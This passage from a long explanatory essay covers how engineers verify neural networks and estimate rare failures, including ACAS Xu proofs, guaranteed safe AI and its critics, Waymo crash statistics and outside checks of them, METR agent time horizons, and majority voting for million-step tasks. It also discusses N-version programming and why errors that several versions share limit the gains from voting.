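which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Since the inputs of a network can also be fractions, we add a penalty for each, min(a, 1 − a), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of the clause scores minus the penalties. With m clauses, the output reaches m exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output stays below m could therefore quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

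As with Rice's theorem, the worst case doesn't rule out verifying a particular network. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its designers replaced a very large table of advice with 45 small networks, each with 300 units. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn or no action.

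In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University introduced a verifier called Reluplex and used it on neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that under certain conditions the networks never advise "no action" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The verifier also found an input that violated another requirement. One network had 300 units, each of which could be active or inactive, so checking every combination would have meant about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The proofs depended on avoiding nearly all of them.

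People can state such requirements for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities with an obvious meaning. But the proofs cover only the system's advice. Proving that two aircraft will not collide would also require a description of how they move, how accurate their sensors are and how quickly they respond.

ACAS Xu is still a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools. The competition has also used much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, although some of the tests allow only a few pixels to change. VGG-16 is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and less than a thousandth of the size of GPT-3, from 2020. Besides their size, language models are hard to verify because nobody has a specification for a good answer to an arbitrary question.

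### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to obtain guarantees for much more capable systems, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may be about probabilities, for example that

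Pr(the system causes an unacceptable effect) ≤ ε

under every world model that experts consider plausible.

A controller might have to stop a vehicle before it reaches a barrier. At speed v and with deceleration b, the vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres if the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The designers may not know exactly how well the brakes will work, but believe that b is always at least 3. If the controller starts braking 67 metres away, it is provably safe for every value of b from 3 upwards. On dry roads it will brake earlier than necessary. On ice, where b might be 1, the vehicle needs 200 metres and hits the barrier, although the proof contains no mistake, because b is lower than the designers assumed.

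In a critique of such plans published the same year, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols in a model, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model. Braking is simple to model, but nobody has a model of a new molecule's effects on the human body that is both complete enough and fast enough to calculate with, nor the measurements to put into it. Dickson doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles soon. He also points out that a certificate sent with a machine cannot show that the machine is the one described, or that nobody has tampered with it, so people would have to keep inspecting the machine. Floridi's *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) cites Dickson for the view that such guarantees are often possible only in simplified simulations.

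Supporters accept that every guarantee depends on a world model, but reply that the model need not be exact if it includes enough uncertainty to cover the truth, as the range of values for b does. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft this way, using approximate models and safety margins. Writing the world model down also lets critics examine its assumptions one by one.

This reply works where experts know which effects matter and can put limits on them. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. A model broad enough to include every plausible human reaction would probably include a harmful one to almost any advice, so the verifier would approve very little. The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with a limited task, such as running a power grid, and it could cover such systems even when they are too complicated for a person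 to check by hand.

### Floridi's conjecture

Floridi suspects that a general law lies behind these difficulties. He defines the certainty of a system M as

C(M) = 1 − (highest error probability on any input),

so that a system that is always right has a certainty of 1. He defines its scope, S(M), as the Kolmogorov complexity of its set of possible inputs plus that of its set of possible outputs, meaning the lengths of the shortest programs that describe them. His conjecture is that some constant k exists for which

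C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" AI system. If so, any system whose scope exceeds k must sometimes be wrong. Floridi cites Rice's theorem, the no-free-lunch theorems and PAC learning in support, but he has no proof. He suspects that the conjecture may turn out to be a pattern seen in practice rather than a mathematical law.

The inequality as it stands fails for a program that must return whatever text it receives, when the possible inputs are a long list of random texts. The program is always right, so its certainty is 1. We can make its scope as large as we like by lengthening the list, because random texts have no short description. Floridi could reply that a copying program is not "sufficiently expressive", but he would then need to define that phrase in a way that excludes the program without assuming the conclusion.

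His measure also misses what makes a task broad. A short program can describe the set of all texts of up to a thousand characters, so by this definition a chatbot that accepts any of them has a small set of inputs. CompCert accepts an endless variety of C programs, and the proof of its verified parts covers all of them. Unlike a chatbot, it has a precise definition of a correct output.

Floridi recommends building a verified core for critical functions and surrounding it with learned components that handle messy inputs. He draws this advice from the conjecture, but it does not depend on the inequality. His example is a self-driving vehicle with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. Engineers can prove that the controller will stop the vehicle before it hits any obstacle reported in time, but the controller will not brake for a pedestrian the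 network fails to recognise.

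## Driverless cars: showing that failures are rare

To learn how often a driverless car's neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian, engineers have to run the car and count the failures. This takes more driving as the car gets safer, because failures become rarer.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. A car this dangerous, or worse, would therefore produce a clean record of n miles by luck with a probability of at most e^(−pn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below p, the tester must drive far enough to bring that probability down to 1 − C, so

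n = −ln(1 − C)/p.

This is the PAC formula with one rule in the set. At 95% confidence the logarithm is about 3, so a smoke-alarm maker must test about 3,000 alarms without a failure to show that fewer than one in a thousand will fail.

In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used this rate in the formula to calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

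Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Stronger claims require more miles, while claims about injuries or crashes require fewer, because those are much more common than deaths. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, from a test without failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
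| The car's failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than people, when the car really is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the better car has an 80% chance of passing. If the car were only 5% better than people, the test for deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes during the test. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and safer vehicle designs account for much of the fall since then.

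Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale. Fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now covers more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it drives 275 million miles in about 16 months, but would still need more than fifty years to drive 11 billion.

### A billion hours

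Designers of flight-control computers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the formula, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no kind of testing avoids this problem. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, seeing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one computer, and 114 years with ten thousand.

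Some engineers had hoped to extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program at first failed on 98% of inputs. Programmers removed one bug after another until it failed on less than 0.1%, and each fix cut the failure rate about fourfold on average. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

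Faster testing helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only about 1.3 years. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length save no time. Butler and Finelli also doubted that running several separately written programs side by side would solve the problem, because nobody could show that the programs fail independently.

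Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. Suppose an observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then watches a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it survives another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A program that has run for t hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another t hours. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another billion is about one in 100,000. Anyone more confident than this needs very strong evidence of another kind, such as evidence about how the developers wrote the program.

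Probability applies to software failures even though a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) that the uncertainty is about which inputs will come next and which faults are still hidden. They also warn against assuming that a good record in one setting will carry over to another. A bridge that has held a 30-tonne lorry will hold a 25-tonne one, but software that handled the numbers 20 and 30 correctly may still fail on 25.

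### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis don't have to meet the aviation target, and they now have a long record. The figures on Waymo's safety page cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates in the table are per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
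| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer with driverless cars than with human drivers. The reduction was 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

The human crash rates come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters because serious crashes are about four times as common per mile on the San Francisco streets in the comparison as on those in Phoenix. The fair comparison is with the human rate for crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a taxi company's record covers its own vehicles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million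 miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The standard calculation for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for the fleet's long-run average over that distance. If the human rate is right, that range corresponds to a reduction of between about 85% and 99%.

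Even a flawless driver would have some crashes, because a car waiting at a red light can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Perfect driving would therefore mean never causing a crash and avoiding those that can be avoided. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a smaller reduction.

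Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Later updates of the safety page use the same peer-reviewed method, but journal reviewers have not checked each new set of numbers.

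### Checking the company's figures

Waymo chooses the benchmark and supplies the mileage, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, released one in July 2026 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers started from the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Many of these describe trivial contacts that a human driver would never report, such as a scraped underside in a car park. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes they kept.

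Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, which is close to Waymo's own figure even though the method was quite different.

Waymo did less well in some cities and types of crash. Its overall crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles. Its rate of crashes involving cyclists was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from about 60% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

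Teoh and colleagues could make this comparison only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data. They counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a General Motors company, but could not calculate a crash rate. They also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures without verifying them. Companies can black out parts of the crash descriptions they file.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened with nobody in the Waymo, so there were fewer people to injure. This cannot explain the whole difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

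People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction has a larger effect on totals. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, which it calculated by subtracting its own injury crashes from the number it expected of human drivers. If it had counted only the human crashes reported to police, the figure would be a little over 500.

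The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Insurance data partly answer this objection. In a study of 25 million driverless miles, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

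### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths, and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Over the same period, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's 1.09, partly because it counts every vehicle involved and leaves out freeways. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of having none.

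In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo counts fatal crashes in the same category as those that cause serious injuries. It had about three crashes in that category by June 2026, so at most about three were fatal, leaving aside any still waiting for a police report. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance, if the earlier rate still applied. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of three or fewer, and a less than 2% chance of one or none. The strength of the evidence on deaths therefore depends on the exact number.

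The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. It doesn't reveal how large that fall is.

### Updates, recalls and new cities

The testing formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test, but Waymo changes its software regularly and combines the miles from every version in its figures. The company defends this by saying that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and that researchers pool data in the same way when they study automatic emergency braking. It also puts each new version through a separate safety review before release.

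Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If there is one chance in a hundred that an update introduced a dangerous fault, no amount of earlier driving can give more than 99% confidence in the new version. Testing the new version afresh takes time. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over that distance, enough to show whether a version in use for all three months was better than people at avoiding them. They would have had only about one fatal crash, which is too few to make the same comparison for fatal crashes.

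Some updates correct failures in the old software. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo recalled the software, which meant installing a new version. It issued further recalls in 2024, after a car hit a utility pole, and in May 2025, after collisions with gates and chains.

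Another recall, in December 2025, concerned cars that had driven past stopped school buses. This fault may not show up in crash statistics at all, because passing a stopped bus causes no crash unless a child steps into the car's path. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

New cities raise the problem that Littlewood and Strigini described. When Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its figures in June, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance, and a fleet no better than them would have had none 30% of the time. Waymo's cars also had 94% fewer crashes that set off airbags than the benchmark, a difference too large to put down to luck. Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistency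 of the results across cities supports the conclusions.

That consistency is good evidence of how the cars would perform in another warm American city with similar roads. It is much weaker evidence for Denver, where Waymo planned in July 2026 to begin driving without a person at the wheel, because none of the cities in its data has much snow. The figures also leave out freeways, and the company is moving its software to a new model of car.

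### What can stand in for miles

In 2016 Peter Bishop commented on the RAND report in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* and suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. He estimated from RAND's graph that a million miles would then be enough, which a hundred cars could drive in a year.

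The shortcut works only if driverless cars' crashes are as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. Fewer than 2% of Waymo's injury crashes involve a serious injury or a death, compared with about 6% for human drivers in its benchmark, so counting all injuries would have understated the benefit. For other cars, the shortcut could overstate it. A car that parks and queues perfectly but sometimes fails to see people in the dark would have few crashes, but many of them would be fatal. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night.

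Simulation can cover dangerous situations far more often than driving does. The calculation multiplies two numbers for each situation and adds up the results:

failure rate = how often the situation arises × how often the car fails in it.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van once every 10 million miles. If the car passes 3,000 varied simulations of this, the testing formula gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand such encounters, or less than once every 10 billion miles. A car would have to drive 30 billion miles on real roads to meet the situation 3,000 times.

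The answer depends on how realistic the simulation is and on a guess about how often children run into the road. It also covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, which might not include two cars meeting a badly towed truck. Waymo has simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they cannot reveal a mistake that only a computer would make.

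Evidence from a car's design can also replace some test miles. For example, a proof that the brakes respond in time removes one source of failure. Kalra and Paddock thought that even all these methods together might leave the safety of driverless cars uncertain before their release. They recommended limited pilot schemes, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Driverless taxis have spread in roughly this way.

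### What the law asks for

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard that a fallible machine can meet. Ministers must write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. British law already defines careless driving in almost the same words, as driving that falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

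Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver is higher than Waymo's benchmark, which is the average driver in crash statistics. A careful and competent driver is sober and watches the road, while the average includes many people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo does compare its software with an alert, unimpaired driver, but only in simulation. A company could therefore beat the average driver by a wide margin and still have to argue about whether it meets the British standard.

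The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, would have required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Hardly any developer could have complied, because a large collection of labelled photographs will almost certainly contain some wrong labels. The final text asks for data that are error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. The rule does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle-approval laws, but it covers many other uses of AI where mistakes can hurt people.

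### Better than people but imperfect

The case for allowing imperfect driverless cars starts from the harm that human drivers do. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013. If cars 20% safer than human drivers had done a tenth of the driving, about 650 fewer people would have died that year. At that rate, waiting ten years for a nearly perfect car would mean about 6,500 more deaths, unless the delay produced a much better car. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release prevented more harm. Driving on real roads also exposes faults that developers can fix in every car.

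One objection is that a car safer than average could still increase the risk for some people. In the figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes, although drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles. The death rate for sober drivers is therefore probably not much more than 60% of the average. A car 20% safer than average would have a death rate at 80% of the average, so a sober driver who switched to it would take a greater risk. Pedestrians and cyclists would share that risk without having chosen it.

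This objection is strong against a car that is slightly better than average but much weaker against one with Waymo's record, whose serious-crash rate is about 5% of the human benchmark. That record also weakens the worry that cheap taxis will cause more crashes by putting more cars on the road. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each mile of human driving it replaced before the total number of these crashes rose.

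A second objection concerns public trust. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down whole programmes. One involved an Uber car in 2018. In the other, in 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. If releasing cars too early leads to a crash that delays the technology by years, the early release may cause more deaths than it prevents. Nobody can calculate this effect reliably, and the RAND comparison depends on how one estimates it.

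The hardest objection to answer is that the cars share their software. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but a faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars at once, even if the fleet's safety record was good until then. Companies can limit the damage by trying an update on part of the fleet first, but a small trial detects only common faults. A tenth of Waymo's fleet drives about 400,000 miles a week. It would need to drive for around eight months without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the updated cars had a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers.

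## Long tasks: keeping every step right

A driverless taxi that takes a wrong turn can usually find another route and still deliver its passenger. Many long tasks are less forgiving. One wrong digit halfway through a tax calculation makes the final figure wrong, however careful the rest of the work is. If a system gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and any mistake ruins the task, then

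probability of getting all s steps right = p^s.

This is the formula for miles without a crash, with steps in place of miles.

| Steps | Chance of no mistakes at 99% per step | Accuracy per step needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 99.99999% |

A task ten times as long requires an error rate ten times lower for the same chance of success. Real tasks can tolerate more errors than this because some can be corrected, as when a programmer notices that their code has crashed and fixes it. We can only learn how closely AI systems follow the formula by measuring them.

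### How long a task can an agent finish?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, called its 50% *time horizon*. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time.

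Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample:

success rate on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = 0.322 T. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, a 99% horizon of about nine minutes and a 99.9% horizon of under a minute.

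The model roughly fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first results. Its time horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 25%. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that on METR's original tasks it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore 9% of the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate predicts 32%, or 93 minutes. The agent evidently failed a fair number of short tasks and succeeded at some long ones, so length alone explains little of its record.

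Neither figure is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the longer one runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) notes that both figures come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. An agent that improves only on the hardest tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it is no worse at short tasks.

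In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses a reanalysis of METR's data that used the curve

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the scale, and k determines how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at 15% of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon shrinks much more. For the agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, it is about half a minute, compared with nine minutes if the risk were constant.

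METR's curve fits the data slightly better. Ord reports that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon can differ by a factor of twenty, and the data do not show which is right. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

### Bad luck or hard tasks?

Risk can also appear to fall because easy and hard tasks are averaged together. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot show whether risk falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on the easy half of tasks and 15 minutes on the hard half. Its average success rate is 74% on 15-minute tasks, 51% on one-hour tasks and 42% on four-hour tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for every task, 51% at one hour would mean 7% at four. The risk seems to fall even though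 it is constant within each task, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by the first hour.

In repeated attempts at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks and always failed at another third, according to METR. Its results varied only on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. Much of this agent's unreliability therefore came from particular tasks it could not do, and trying those again would not have helped.

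Repeated attempts can test whether the risk of failure is constant. If each task has its own constant failure rate, completing it four times in a row is as risky as completing one task four times as long with the same rate. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found that the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. This suggests that the risk rises with length, the opposite of what Ord inferred from the same organisation's data.

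The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can check from the results alone. Zhao's own estimates for the five leading models in METR's first dataset also point to a rising risk, but in the newer dataset the answer depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. Longer tasks may also be harder for agents in ways that human completion time does not measure. Zhao suggests settling the question by testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

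### Two years of small gains

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability separately from ability. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA collection and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench (tau-bench). Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tools fail.

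They scored consistency on each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

The models became much more accurate over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents mostly coped with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was more accurate on average, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

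The way consistency is scored partly explains the lack of progress. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, and if it improves enough to succeed three times in five, its score falls to 0.04. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from tasks that newer models have learned to do only some of the time. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own.

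### Outvoting mistakes

A system can be more reliable than its parts if it does each step several times and takes the majority answer. With three independent attempts, each wrong 1% of the time, the majority can be wrong only if at least two attempts are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake rises from 37% to 97%. For 1,000 steps, it rises from almost nothing to 74%, or to 99% with five attempts per step.

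The vote has to take place at every step. If a system instead repeated the whole 1,000-step task and compared the final results, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be completely right, so there would be no correct majority.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The discs start stacked on one of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disc, the player has to move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards has to move them all back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and 20 take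 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575.

In earlier tests, a language model had to write out the whole list of moves. Models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, which take 31 or 63 moves, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate request to the model for each move. Each request contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with one move and the resulting position, and both went into the next request, so it never had to keep track of the thousands of earlier moves.

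For each move, the researchers collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. A short argument shows how much this helps. Suppose a reply is right with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer three ahead, and swap all the right and wrong votes. The result is a series that ends with the wrong answer three ahead. The original has three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning series has such a mirror image, so

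odds of choosing the wrong answer = ((1 − p)/p)³.

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, which makes these odds about one in a billion. Over 1,048,575 moves, that gives a 99.9% chance of no mistakes. Requiring a lead of two votes would have given only a 35% chance, and without voting the chance would have been less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰. Each vote added to the required lead reduces the error rate about a thousandfold, so even a much longer task needs only slightly more voting.

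The system solved the puzzle without a single wrong move. It needed at least three replies per move, which took more than 3.1 million requests. The researchers had compared the likely cost of several models and chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. They say this saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they considered. They estimate that an expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had made no mistakes.

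Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps in advance and included a strategy for finding the next move in every request. They also knew the correct answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the model and the voting rule accordingly. An ordinary program of a few lines solves the same puzzle perfectly. They accept this, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one.

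Few long tasks divide so neatly. In Towers of Hanoi, anyone can choose the next move from just the position of the discs and the last move. METR's typical long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems, and understanding these requires remembering what has already failed. Nobody can list the steps of such a task beforehand. Voting also doesn't correct a bad plan, since the voters would carry it out faithfully. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models divide up the work themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

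### Voters who share a mistake

The formulas for voting assume that the attempts fail independently. If every attempt instead gives the same wrong answer on one step in a thousand, no amount of voting can bring the error rate below 0.1%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is at most 37%.

Meyerson and colleagues found signs of such traps. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never went wrong on the same move. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Many of the shared errors came with very long or badly formatted replies, which suggested that the model had gone wrong early on. The researchers had set the system to discard such replies and ask again. This barely changed the average error rate but removed some of the shared errors, which are the ones that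 can mislead a vote.

Engineers met the same problem decades earlier with programs written by people. In *N-version programming*, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions written separately also fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but several often failed on the same input. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

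Some supporters of the method disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. The experiment shows that keeping programmers apart is not enough to make their mistakes independent, but it covered only one problem, so it does not show how much mistakes would overlap in other programs. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), also reports that versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.

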